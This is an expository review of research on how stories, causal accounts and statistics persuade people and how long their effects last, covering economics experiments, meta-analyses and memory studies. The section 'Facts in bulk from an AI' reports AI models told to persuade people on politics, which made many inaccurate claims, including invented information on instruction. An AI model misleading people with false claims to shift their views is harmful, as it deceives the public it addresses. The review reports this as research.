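A more careful listener also asks how often new managers transform funds in this way. Suppose the answer is 1 in 50. Then among 1,000 funds with a new manager, 20 have improved and the results of the other 980 are due to luck. About 13 of the 20 will show two failures followed by two successes, but so will about 61 of the 980. Only 13 of these 74 funds have improved, so the probability that the story is true is about 18%. If we weight both accounts by their probabilities, the chance of success next year is about 57%. The record is good evidence for the story because it raises the story's probability from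 2% to 18%, but the story is still probably false.

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's own example, which doesn't depend on such convenient figures, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor begins by treating every success rate as equally likely. If one rate applies to all five startups, the record has a probability of 1/60, and the next startup has about a 57% chance of success. A persuader who wants the investor's money says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups matter. Under that account, two failures in a row have a probability of 1/3 and three successes a probability of 1/4, so the whole record has a probability of 1/12. The forecast for the next startup rises to 80%. The single-rate account is the true one in this example, but the false account fits the record five times as well.

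Part of this advantage comes from choosing the turning point after seeing the results. The change could have come after the first, second, third or fourth startup. If the investor had treated all four as equally likely in advance, the record would have had a probability of 3.8% under "something changed". That is still higher than 1.7%, but by a factor of 2.3 instead of five. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't correct for this. They point out that even scientists find it hard to allow for hypotheses chosen after looking at the data.

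They also assume that listeners need someone else to supply an account, have no opinion beforehand about which accounts are likely, and do not discount an account because its source is biased. They relaxed some of these strong assumptions, by making listeners more skeptical of biased persuaders or letting them average over several accounts, and report similar main results.

But listeners must reject some accounts that fit. The best-fitting account is that the fund was bound to fail twice and then succeed twice, which gives its record a probability of one, yet nobody would find it persuasive. Schwartzstein and Sunderam deal with this by assuming that listeners will consider only certain accounts, and Pennington and Hastie's jurors reject a story that seems implausible. In both theories, people use some of their prior knowledge, but only to decide whether an account is acceptable. They should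 also use it to decide how much better one acceptable account has to fit than another.

### Why persuaders cannot prove anything they like

Even listeners with no view of an account usually have some view of its conclusion, and that restricts what a persuader can achieve. Say the listener starts by giving the conclusion a probability of $p$, and the account raises this to $q$. By Bayes' rule,

$$q = \frac{p \times \Pr(\text{facts} \mid \text{conclusion})}{\text{fit}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{fit} \le \frac{p}{q}$$

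because no probability is greater than one. An account that raises a conclusion from 10% to 50% can therefore make the facts at most 20% probable, while an account that leaves beliefs where they were can make the facts certain. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe this as a trade-off between fit and movement.

In their example, nobody can use one successful free throw to persuade a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James. If the fan thinks one player in a million is that good, an account that raises the probability to 50% must imply that players almost never make free throws, and the fan has seen thousands made.

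Because of this trade-off, persuaders can shift beliefs the most when the true account fits the data poorly, as it does when results are largely random. If luck alone makes each of a fund's years good or bad with equal probability, the true account gives any particular four-year record a probability of only 1/16, so a false account can easily fit better. More data may not help, because a longer random record fits the true account even less well and gives a persuader more points at which to claim that something changed.

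### Advisers, investors and invented explanations

Barron and Fries (*Narrative Persuasion*, 2024) tested the theory on people playing financial advisers and investors. Both saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its yearly chance of success was fixed under each one. The adviser told the investor when the change had happened and what the two chances were, but was free to lie. The investor then estimated the current chance of success.

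Some advisers earned more if the investor became optimistic, some if the investor became pessimistic, and some if the investor was accurate. Investors did not know which kind they had. In an example from the paper, the company's chance of success actually fell from 66% to 50% when the new executive arrived in year 6. An adviser who wants an optimistic investor could make an inflated forecast of 72% fit the company's record by claiming that the change happened in year 3 and raised the chance from 33%.

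In Barron and Fries's experiment, investors ended up further from the truth with a biased adviser than with an honest one, even when they knew the adviser had seen only the same record as they had. A large part of the reason was how well the adviser's account fit that record. Investors were less likely to believe an account when Barron and Fries deliberately made it fit worse. Advisers seemed to expect this, since they adjusted their claims about the past to fit the record as well as inflating or deflating the forecast.

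In one round, investors saw the true account beside an adviser's and chose the one they thought was closer to the truth. They chose the adviser's 49% of the time, so they did no better than a coin toss, but this doesn't show that people prefer false accounts. The true account had no special advantage in fitting the data, because ten random results often look unlike the process that produced them. Barron and Fries also tried three changes to the setting that might have protected investors, and none brought the average investor closer to the truth.

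### True patterns and false causes

A persuader can mislead people about causes without stating a single false fact. Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, showed participants records of a choice between blue and green, a result that was either on or off, and a symbol that was either a triangle or a hash sign. Four combinations occurred equally often:

| Choice | Result | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
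| Blue | On | Triangle |
| Blue | Off | Hash |
| Green | On | Hash |
| Green | Off | Hash |

Participants decided how often to choose blue, and they earned money when the result was "on". Both colors gave "on" half the time, so the choice did not affect their chance of earning money. Participants paid a cost for moving away from an even split, so the best answer was to choose blue 50% of the time.

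Some participants then received advice to choose blue more often, because the triangle appears only with blue and the result is always on when there is a triangle. Both observations are true, but the advice wrongly implies that the triangle turns the result on. The triangle appears because the choice was blue and the result was on.

Someone who believes the advice would calculate in two steps. Blue brings a triangle half the time, and triangles always come with "on". The other half of the time blue brings a hash, and one hash in three comes with "on". Green always brings a hash. So the believer expects

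$$\text{blue: } \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3} \qquad\qquad \text{green: } \tfrac{1}{3}$$

when the correct figure for both is 1/2. Other participants received advice that pointed the opposite way. It said that blue always fails when the symbol is a hash, so they should choose green more often to counteract this. That observation is also true.

Among 1,527 people online, those who received the advice favoring blue chose it 18 percentage points more often, on average, than those who received the advice favoring green. A group of 103 university students, most of them graduate students, behaved similarly. The advice shifted both groups' choices less than the theory predicts. In another version, blue made "on" less likely, with a 1/3 chance compared with 2/3 for green, but the advice to choose blue still led many participants to choose it more than half the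 time.

Many people made the mistake before anyone advised them. Participants initially chose blue 57% of the time, and only a quarter of them chose a rate close to 50%. When Charles and Kendall asked 201 others to write advice for future participants, 37% explained correctly that the color made no difference, while 14.5% came up with the false story about the triangle on their own. The people who wrote the false story generally followed their own advice and felt more certain than those who gave correct advice. So Schwartzstein and Sunderam's assumption that listeners need somebody to supply an account is too strong, and a false account can spread without anyone intending to deceive.

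### The appeal of a hopeful account

The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler proposed in 2020 that people choose between causal accounts partly by how much hope each one offers. As Charles and Kendall describe the theory, people adopt the account that leads them to expect the best outcome from acting on it.

Charles and Kendall give the hypothetical example of parents who hear that social media causes depression. Suppose that depressed teenagers turn to social media instead. Both accounts explain why depression and heavy social media use go together, but the false one can survive because it is more encouraging. It gives parents something to do by implying that a ban will help, whereas the true account implies that a ban will achieve nothing.

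The experiment with colors gives this idea only limited support. The false story about the triangle was more hopeful than the correct summary, because it implied that choosing blue would pay, while the summary recommended an even split. But when participants saw both, their choices on average fell between the two. When Charles and Kendall asked participants how likely each of two competing accounts was, 92% of the answers gave some weight to both. They found the same tendency with familiar political topics, such as gun rights and taxation. People therefore seem to compromise between accounts more than either Eliaz and Spiegler's theory or the basic version of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's allows. Hope may still affect how much weight each account receives.

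### Rivals, contrary facts and new data

People reject accounts that the facts plainly contradict. *Causal Persuasion* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites experiments by Sandro Ambuehl and Heidi Thysen in which participants were remarkably good at this. A persuader therefore needs an account that fits the data, but many false accounts do. The paper also describes a more demanding listener, who accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every alternative, including that the cause runs the other way, and who would therefore not have accepted the triangle.

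Competition also restrains persuaders. If a rival's account fits the facts closely, a persuader has to match it, which leaves less room for a biased conclusion. Barron and Fries found that the better the competing account fitted, the better advisers made their own fit and the less they distorted the forecast. But Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that competition doesn't necessarily lead listeners to the truth. The accounts that fit best tend to make the facts unsurprising, which gives listeners no reason to change their minds. Rival persuaders can therefore leave everyone with their original beliefs, even when the facts should have changed them.

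Offering a weak competing story may be worse than offering none. Hastie cites a 2002 study by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which mock jurors were more likely to convict on a weak prosecution case if the defense offered a weak story than if it offered no story. This isn't necessarily irrational, since jurors may assume that the defense would have told a better story if it had one.

New results test the story in a way the persuader could not prepare for. Two more successes would raise the careful listener's belief in the fund's new manager from 18% to 41%, and two failures would lower it to less than 1%. The listener who judges only by fit reacts more slowly. After one failure, the story still fits better, because the five-year record has a probability of 0.066 under the story and 0.031 under pure chance. Chance fits better only after a second failure, when the probabilities are 0.007 and 0.016.

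By then the persuader may have a new story, for example that the manager lost interest after two good years and the chance of success fell back to 10%. Under that story, the whole six-year record has a probability of 0.53. A listener who still looks only at fit will believe it, and will be as sure that the fund will fail as he was that it would succeed.

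## Do stories persuade people more than statistics do?

Researchers who compare stories directly with statistics find little difference, on average, in how much they persuade people. Psychologists do, however, have a well-developed theory of why people are easier to persuade when they aren't checking whether a story is accurate. Most people reading a novel or watching a film aren't trying to judge its accuracy, and they seldom have anything to check it against. The investors in Barron and Fries's experiment, by contrast, could check an adviser's account against the company's record.

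### Getting lost in a story

Someone deep in a novel may not notice another person entering the room. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) call this state transportation and describe it as a blend of attention, imagery and feeling, all focused on the story. They measured it by having readers rate 15 statements from "not at all" to "very much", for a total score between 15 and 105. Agreeing with "I wanted to learn how the narrative ended" raised the score, and agreeing with "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative" lowered it.

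Most of Green and Brock's experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a mall. Its average absorption score was 74 in a small test with students. When they replaced the murder with a clown blowing bubbles, the score fell to 62.

Three experiments with 440 students in total compared the more absorbed half of the story's readers with the less absorbed half. The more absorbed readers tended to hold beliefs that the story implied but never stated, such as that stabbings are common and that the world is unjust. The differences were modest, and some were too small to be reliable in a single experiment. In the largest experiment, the two halves differed by about a third of a standard deviation in how common they thought stabbings were. Labelling the story as a newspaper report, fiction or a doctor's dream made no consistent difference.

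Green and Brock's main explanation is that absorbed readers argue back less. Their attention is on the story, so contradicting facts do not readily come to mind, and stopping to look for them would spoil the enjoyment. Stories also usually imply their conclusions, which gives readers few claims to argue with, and people tend to treat stories as entertainment.

To test this, Green and Brock had 69 students go back through the story and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled an average of 4.1 passages and the less absorbed half 10.5. This fits the theory, but the cause could also run the other way, because noticing false passages makes it hard to stay absorbed. In a later study of 152 students, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, the more absorbed readers also found the story more realistic, which fits either explanation.

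To show that absorption changes beliefs, Green and Brock had to vary how absorbed people were. In their fourth experiment, students read about a boy and his dog who are starving on drifting ice but refuse to harm each other, and are eventually rescued by a pilot. Some students read the story normally, while others searched it for words too hard for a fourth-grader. The search lowered the average absorption score from 64 to 59. On a seven-point measure of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the normal readers averaged 4.86, the word-searchers 4.65, and people who had not read the story 4.50.

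The search therefore removed more than half of the story's effect on beliefs. This is the best evidence that absorption matters, but it is not conclusive. A five-point fall in absorption seems small for such a large loss, so searching for words may have reduced the story's effect in some simpler way. The people who searched for words also remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for one of their two measures of comprehension, the difference in beliefs was no longer statistically significant, but it remained significant when they adjusted for the other.

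### What else could explain it?

Readers may change their minds because they like or trust a character, whether or not the story absorbs them. Green and Brock found that absorbed readers liked the characters more, but this liking could explain the link between absorption and belief for only one of the four beliefs they tested. Another theory, from the psychologist Albert Bandura, is that people learn from characters much as they learn from real people, and copy the ones who do well.

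Stories may also persuade people because they do not look like attempts to persuade. People resist pressure to change, so a leaflet that tells smokers to quit may prompt them to think of reasons not to. A drama in which a smoker falls ill may not provoke this resistance, even if the viewer is only half watching.

In their meta-analysis, *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, Oschatz and Marker (2020) tried to measure how much of the effect absorption explains. Immediately after exposure, stories were 0.14 standard deviations more persuasive than messages without a story. In the seven studies that measured absorption, it accounted for only about 0.01 of the stories' advantage. Oschatz and Marker warn that seven studies are too few for a firm figure. Absorption is also hard to compare across formats, because some signs of it, such as wanting to know the ending,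 rarely apply to a leaflet. Green and Appel (2024) still count reduced resistance to persuasion among the likely effects of transportation. They may well be right, but the evidence that absorption is the main reason stories persuade is weak.

### Stories against statistics

Researchers have often compared stories with statistics, though Green and Brock did not. These comparisons usually use two messages that argue for the same conclusion, one built around a single person's case and the other around figures.

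In 1997, Allen and Preiss pooled 15 investigations and found that statistics were slightly more persuasive than stories. The correlation between type of evidence and persuasion was 0.101, equivalent to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. In 2022, Xu's meta-analysis of 65 comparisons with 13,113 participants found a correlation of 0.016, which is indistinguishable from zero. Its margin of error ruled out an average difference of more than about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction.

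Even if stories and statistics are equally persuasive, stories may still have too much influence. As in the Volvo example, a statistic that summarizes hundreds of cases should usually count for more than a single case, although a case can contain information that the statistic leaves out, such as what an illness is like to live with.

An average of zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Freling and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, found such a pattern in 61 papers. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, such as when an issue involved a severe threat, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when the threat was mild, the issue was unrelated to health or it affected other people. If this is right, another patient's story is more likely to sway a patient choosing a treatment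 than a story about road repairs is to sway a voter.

Xu's results only partly agree. Stories and statistics were about equally persuasive overall on both health and other topics, but stories did better in health messages that encouraged prevention. Differences between groups of studies are less certain than the overall averages, because studies of health messages differ from other studies in more than topic, and researchers who divide a set of studies in enough ways will find some differences by chance.

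The result also depends on what researchers measure. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that in health campaigns, statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. They suggest that people process statistics and form beliefs and attitudes mainly by thinking, while their intentions and responses to stories depend more on feeling. A smoker might accept the figures on lung cancer without planning to quit, then decide to quit after hearing what happened to a neighbor.

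Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, similarly found that stories about the environment increased people's intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on the circumstances and was stronger when the figures were local. But stories also made people think the risks were greater, especially when presented as videos, so statistics do not always have the advantage in changing beliefs. Overall, though, the evidence that stories are better at prompting action is stronger than the evidence that they are better at changing beliefs. This fits with Graeber and colleagues' finding that statistics initially moved beliefs more than stories did.

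### Stories against nothing at all

Much of the evidence that stories persuade people comes from experiments that did not compare stories with statistics or any other way of making the same point. The appendix to *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment* describes many of these. In one, 193 people watched episodes of either *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a sitcom about Muslims in a small town, or *Friends*. In another, 100 Nigerians either watched a film about the stigma of HIV or watched nothing.

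Experiments like these find clear effects. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, report correlations of 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behavior, although the behavior figure comes from only five studies. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled 63 comparisons involving films, television and radio. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, with 0.32 for beliefs, 0.28 for attitudes, 0.30 for intentions and 0.21 for behavior. It was 0.32 in laboratory experiments but only 0.11 in field experiments, and the field figure was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

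These results show that stories can change minds, but not that the story format caused the change. The audience also received information and arguments that the control group did not, and a lecture with the same content might have worked as well.

Rahmani and colleagues also pooled 14 comparisons in which both groups received equivalent information. In one, women watched an 11-minute film about cervical cancer that was either a story or an interview with a doctor. Stories had an average advantage of 0.23 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from −0.13 to 0.60. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, found a smaller but statistically significant advantage for stories. It appeared in audio and video but not in print. These results do not conflict with Xu's, because an interview with a doctor is not a statistic either.

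The table converts the averages to standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size where a meta-analysis reported correlations. A positive figure favors stories.

| What the researchers compared stories with | Meta-analysis | Average advantage of stories |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Allen and Preiss | −0.20 |
| Statistics | Xu | About 0 |
| A message without a story | Shen and colleagues | 0.13 |
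| A message without a story | Oschatz and Marker | 0.14 |
| A message without a story | Rahmani and colleagues | 0.23 (could be zero) |
| No message or an unrelated one | Rahmani and colleagues | 0.24 |
| No message or an unrelated one | Braddock and Dillard | 0.35 to 0.47 |

Rahmani and colleagues found that stories beat no message by 0.24 and equivalent messages by 0.23, which together would mean that the equivalent messages were hardly better than no message. More likely, the 0.23 is too high, since it comes from a small and largely different set of experiments. Oschatz and Marker's 0.14 is a better guide, though they found a difference of only 0.02 for beliefs.

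Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract an audience. Experimenters usually decide who watches what, while people at home can turn off a lecture. Participants in several experiments enjoyed the story more than the equivalent message, but none of the experiments that compared the two let people choose what to watch. If more people choose to watch the story, it could change more minds without being any more persuasive to each viewer.

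### Facts in bulk from an AI

Researchers can also compare stories and facts by having an AI model argue for the same position in different styles. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 19 AI models, the newest from spring 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with a model for an average of nine minutes. The researchers told the model to persuade participants and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies.

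The strategies included storytelling, supplying plenty of facts and evidence, a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and moral reframing, which connects a position to the listener's own values. Supplying facts worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation, while the basic instruction shifted them by 8.3. The second-best strategy shifted them by 9.7, so storytelling was at least 0.9 points behind facts.

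The number of checkable claims seemed to matter a great deal. When told to supply facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. This is only a correlation, and the strategies differed in other ways, but the researchers found the same link when they trained models to be more persuasive.

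When the models gave more facts, they also made more false claims. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. For that version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to supply facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Those conversations contained about 22 claims each, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

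The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people more. The inaccuracy may be a side effect of producing so many claims.

These experiments are good evidence that stories don't always persuade people more than facts do, but they don't show that careful analysis is more persuasive. Few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes, and a one-sided list of facts leaves out most of what careful analysis requires, such as contrary evidence and a statement of uncertainty. Making many claims may persuade people partly by making the speaker seem well informed. The comparison may also have been unfair to stories, since an exchange of short messages gives people little chance to become absorbed in one. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the participants were paid, and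 that it is unclear how many people would sit through such a conversation in everyday life.

They expected that AI could become more persuasive than the best human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has since beaten human experts at persuasion.

### Words or numbers

Experts who want to persuade often use words instead of numbers. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, had academic researchers describe research findings to policymakers using either numbers or words. Some had an incentive to be accurate, and others to push the policymakers' estimates in a particular direction. According to a University of Warwick briefing, the researchers chose words 12.5% of the time when the goal was accuracy and 41% of the time when it was persuasion. Members of the public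 behaved similarly in a separate experiment about the probabilities of abstract events.

The registered plan for the study, *Numbers Tell, but Words Sell* (2024), explains that words might appeal to a persuader because one word can stand for many numbers. For example, a researcher who thinks a policy has a 55% chance of working would be lying if they wrote "80%", but they could defend writing "likely", which some readers will take to mean 80%. Thaler and colleagues found that experts did slant their words more than their numbers, and that their messages persuaded recipients.

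A storyteller, like someone who uses words instead of numbers, can leave out how likely something is. For example, a person can describe a friend's terrible reaction to a drug without saying how often such reactions occur. Listeners make their own estimate, and even if it is wrong, the speaker has said nothing false.

Numbers can be persuasive too. The behavioral scientist Katy Milkman has studied what she calls quantification fixation, a tendency to give more weight to things that come with a number. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How numbers drive behavioral decision making*, she says this doesn't contradict the power of a good story. To raise money for a charity, she would still tell an emotional story about a particular family, and she recommends combining a story with an impressive score. Experiments that compare stories with statistics have to separate the two, but persuaders can use both.

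## Why do stories last after statistics fade and corrections arrive?

Most persuasion experiments measure people's views within minutes of the message. In everyday life, people often act on something they heard days or months earlier, and by then they may have forgotten it or learned it was wrong.

### A day later

The clearest evidence on forgetting comes from an experiment by Graeber and colleagues, who asked people twice, a day apart, how likely a product review was to be positive. Each participant judged three imaginary products, and received a statistic about one, a story about another and no information about the third. Someone with no information should have answered 50%. Participants knew from the start that the information would still affect their chance of a $30 bonus when they answered again on the second day.

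The 2022 version of the study gives these averages for 985 people:

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from 50%, straight away | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Shift from 50%, a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share who remembered what kind of information they had received and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

Statistics moved people's beliefs about 2 points more than stories did on the first day, but almost 7 points less on the second. This reversal happened because people forgot the statistic, not because they gave the story too much weight. Bayesian updating based only on the ratings, ignoring details such as the stale fish, would have moved beliefs by 22.0 points after a statistic and 18.7 after a story. Participants came close to both figures on the first day. On the second day they fell short of both, by much more for the statistic.

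The average belief moved part of the way back to 50% because people who had forgotten whether the information was good or bad went back to about 50%, while those who remembered kept almost all of their original shift. For statistics, if 27% of people keep a shift of 20.6 points and the rest keep none, the average is 5.6 points, exactly what the researchers found. The same calculation for stories gives 11.2 points, a little below the actual 12.3. Only 7% of people correctly recalled the statistic they had seen, but knowing that the reviews were mostly bad was enough to produce a similar estimate.

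### How one memory gets in the way of another

To explain the difference, Graeber and colleagues adapted a model of memory by the economist Pedro Bordalo and others. A question about the restaurant acts as a cue, which tends to bring back memories that resemble it. Some of these are the wrong ones, such as what the person read about another product in the same session. The chance of retrieving the right memory is

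$$\text{chance of recall} = \frac{1}{1 + s_1 + s_2 + \dots}$$

where each $s$ is the similarity between the right memory and one of its competitors, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

A memory of a statistic contains little besides the product, a couple of numbers and the experiment, and every other memory from the session also includes the experiment. A memory of a story also contains the rude waiter and the sushi that fell apart, which would not appear in a review of a video game. People would remember both the statistic and the story if no other memories competed with them. But suppose that two other memories do compete, and that each has a similarity of 0.8 to the statistic but only 0.3 to the story. The chance of recall is then 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.8), or 38%, for the statistic and 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 63%, for the story.

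The model therefore predicts that stories have little advantage over statistics when there is nothing to confuse them with. Graeber and colleagues tested this on 1,018 people by varying the number of products. With a single product, the effects of stories and statistics faded about equally. The gap widened with three products and again with six, mainly because people forgot more of the statistics. The three products added in the six-product version came with no information, so participants had more products to mix up without having more facts to remember.

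A story may not last if people hear several others that are easy to confuse with it. In another experiment, participants read a favorable story about a bar and unfavorable ones about a restaurant and a café. When one story was about decor, another about food and the third about service, 47% of participants remembered the bar's review correctly the next day, and the bar's story still moved beliefs by an average of 4.4 points. When all three were about decor, 37% remembered the review correctly, and the average effect was 1.3 points. Even when the topics differed, the bar's story lost about three-quarters of its initial 18.7-point effect in a day, about the same proportion that statistics lost in the main experiment.

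People can remember a bare figure for longer if they attach details to it. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a typical review and write it down, the information moved their beliefs by 7.3 points a day later, compared with 5.4 without the exercise, and 43% remembered it, compared with 33%. These figures combine people who had received a statistic with people who had received a single rating without a story. The invented reviews contained no new information and did not change people's initial estimates, so they seem to have helped only by making the memory more distinctive.

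Emotion explains only part of the gap in recall between stories and statistics. Participants remembered 61% of the stories whose details matched the rating and 49% of those with neutral details, compared with 27% of the statistics. The evidence is less consistent on whether a story must resemble the question that prompts people to recall it. In the 2022 version, people remembered a story about a bar somewhat less often if its content had nothing to do with bars (40% compared with 47%), but chance could explain the difference. In the journal version, Graeber and colleagues report that a closer resemblance improves recall.

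The general idea is old in psychology, where many researchers think interference causes much more forgetting than the passage of time does. But related memories can also support each other, as the title of *Semantic relatedness proactively benefits learning, memory, and interdependence across episodes* suggests. Someone who knows a lot about restaurant ratings may remember a new one more easily, but the participants had no such knowledge of imaginary products.

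### Stories and essays

Psychologists have more often compared stories with essays than with statistics. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) pooled 150 such comparisons from 78 samples and 33,078 people. Stories had an average advantage of 0.55 standard deviations for memory and comprehension together, and 0.72 for memory alone. An advantage of 0.72 means the average person remembers a story better than about 76% of people remember an essay. In one of the experiments, 120 adults recalled an average of 34% of a story and 18% of an essay.

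Mar and colleagues give several possible reasons. Stories resemble everyday life, in which people pursue goals and one event leads to another, so readers can easily fill in what the writer leaves out. If a character's friends don't invite her to a party, readers know without being told that she will feel hurt. Essays more often contain unfamiliar ideas and words, and they arouse less emotion. Graeber and colleagues instead think the advantage comes from distinctive details, which essays can have too. If they are right, an essay full of such details should last about as well as a story.

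The meta-analysis is weaker evidence on lasting memory than its size suggests. About 24,700 of its 33,078 participants come from a single study, which measured comprehension. Only four studies tested people after a delay, and their average result was too uncertain to rule out an advantage for essays. In most comparisons, the researchers did not try to match the content of the story and the essay, so people may have remembered the stories better because the stories covered simpler subjects.

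Among the memory studies, those with less precise results tended to report larger effects, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Mar and colleagues obtained two unpublished studies, and in all four memory comparisons in those studies, people remembered the essay slightly better than the story. The true advantage of stories is therefore probably smaller than 0.72, though unpublished results would have to lower the estimate a great deal to eliminate it.

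### Does the persuasive advantage grow with time?

The persuasive advantage of stories might grow over time if people remember stories better, or if absorbed readers keep thinking about the characters. It could also shrink, because readers who are enjoying a story may not think hard about its arguments, and opinions tend to last longer when people have thought them through. Oschatz and Marker examined whether the advantage grew in 14 studies that compared a story with another kind of message, such as a brochure, both immediately and 1 to 180 days later.

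The average advantage hardly changed, going from 0.14 standard deviations at first to 0.16 after the delay. After the delay, it was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.13 for intentions, 0.15 for behavior and 0.11 for beliefs, though the result for beliefs was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All but two of the studies were about health.

Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage persists over the periods studied, though it was smaller in measurements taken after longer delays, by 0.002 standard deviations per day. They describe this as close to zero, but over two months it would add up to 0.12, most of the advantage. The figures measure only the difference between the two messages, so they don't show how much of either message's effect was left.

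Stories gained 9 points on statistics in a day but gained nothing on brochures in several weeks. One likely reason is that a brochure contains arguments and examples, which are easier to remember than a statistic like "4 of 13". Another is that the brochure studies tested a single message, so their participants may have been more like the people who judged only one product, for whom stories had almost no advantage in memory.

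### When a story turns out to be wrong

When people learn that the source of a belief was mistaken, they often give up the belief only in part. They still reason from the discredited information even when they remember the correction, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994) describes an experiment in which people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked to explain details of the fire, such as the smoke, many people still mentioned the paint or the gas. One explanation is that the correction removes the cause of the fire without supplying another, and people would rather keep a discredited cause than have none.

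Musolff and colleagues tested whether the form of the false information makes a difference. They asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had rated each of four imaginary companies as good. Participants learned one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a short explanation, which the researchers call a story. There was an even chance that the verdict was about a different company. After giving an estimate, participants found out which company the verdict was about and estimated again. If it was about a different company, the right answer was now exactly 50%.

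| Average shift toward the analyst's verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict with story |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning which company it concerned | 9.3 points | 18.1 points |
| After learning that it concerned this company | 16.7 points | 25.5 points |
| After learning that it concerned another company | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |

People handled the verdict well when it came without a story. One favorable analyst raises the expected share of favorable analysts from a half to about two-thirds, a shift of roughly 17 points. After learning that the verdict concerned another company, people discarded most of the story's effect, but about 4 points remained, roughly three times as much as after the verdict alone.

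In another experiment, participants had to confirm that they had read the correction, so they had not simply missed it. A shift of 4.3 points still remained after a story, and none after a bare verdict. In a further version, participants learned that the information was about another company before they saw it. The story still moved them by 3.5 points and the verdict by 0.5. They had no earlier belief to give up, so they had failed to ignore the story rather than failed to take a correction into account. Unlike the warehouse fire correction, this one left no event unexplained.

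A shift of 4 points on a 100-point scale is small, and the setting was artificial. The companies did not exist, and participants answered within minutes, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last even a day. The stories were also hardly stories in the sense used here. One praised the "exceptional caliber" of a company's leaders but described no particular event. Musolff and colleagues reply that short, generic texts about imaginary companies should make the effect smaller than it would be in real life. That is plausible, but people outside the laboratory also have other knowledge to check a story against.

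They suggest that the effect helps explain the influence of Ronald Reagan's story about a Chicago "welfare queen" who used several names to collect hundreds of thousands of dollars in benefits. Reagan began telling the story in his 1976 presidential campaign. Journalists later showed that it was substantially exaggerated, yet it shaped opinion for decades. A leftover effect of a few points may have contributed, but Reagan also told the story repeatedly, and many listeners must never have heard the correction.

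### Why people cannot fully discard it

Musolff and colleagues explain the result by mental simulation, here imagining what the company is like. When people read about a superb leadership team, they think of well-run companies they know, which raises their opinion of a typical company. They then factor in the analyst's verdict. When they learn that the verdict was about another company, they discard it but keep their higher opinion of a typical company.

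Suppose thinking about good companies raises someone's starting estimate from 50% to 54%, and the verdict then raises it to 70%. After the correction, the person subtracts the verdict's 16 points and arrives at 54%. To get back to 50%, they would have to notice that their starting estimate had also changed.

If this is right, a story that is neither flattering nor critical should have little lasting effect, since it brings good and bad companies to mind equally. Musolff and colleagues tested this on 750 people with stories that described a company's offices, products and internal divisions. After the correction, the remaining shift was 1.7 points with a neutral story and 0.8 with the verdict alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the margin of error extended to 2.4 points, which is as large as the difference in the original written version. The result fits the theory but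 doesn't rule out that neutral stories have a similar effect to flattering or critical ones. If they don't, neutral details affect memory and belief differently, because they helped people remember a rating in the review experiment.

To look for simulation more directly, the researchers asked another 1,000 people to describe their impression of each company aloud after the correction. Software rated their tone of voice as more positive after favorable information than after unfavorable, and this gap was about twice as large when they had heard a story. People also reported imagining the company more vividly after a story (3.7 on a seven-point scale) than after a bare verdict (3.0). These results show that the story was still on people's minds, but not that imagining the company changed their estimates, since someone who has heard only a bare verdict has very little to imagine or talk about.

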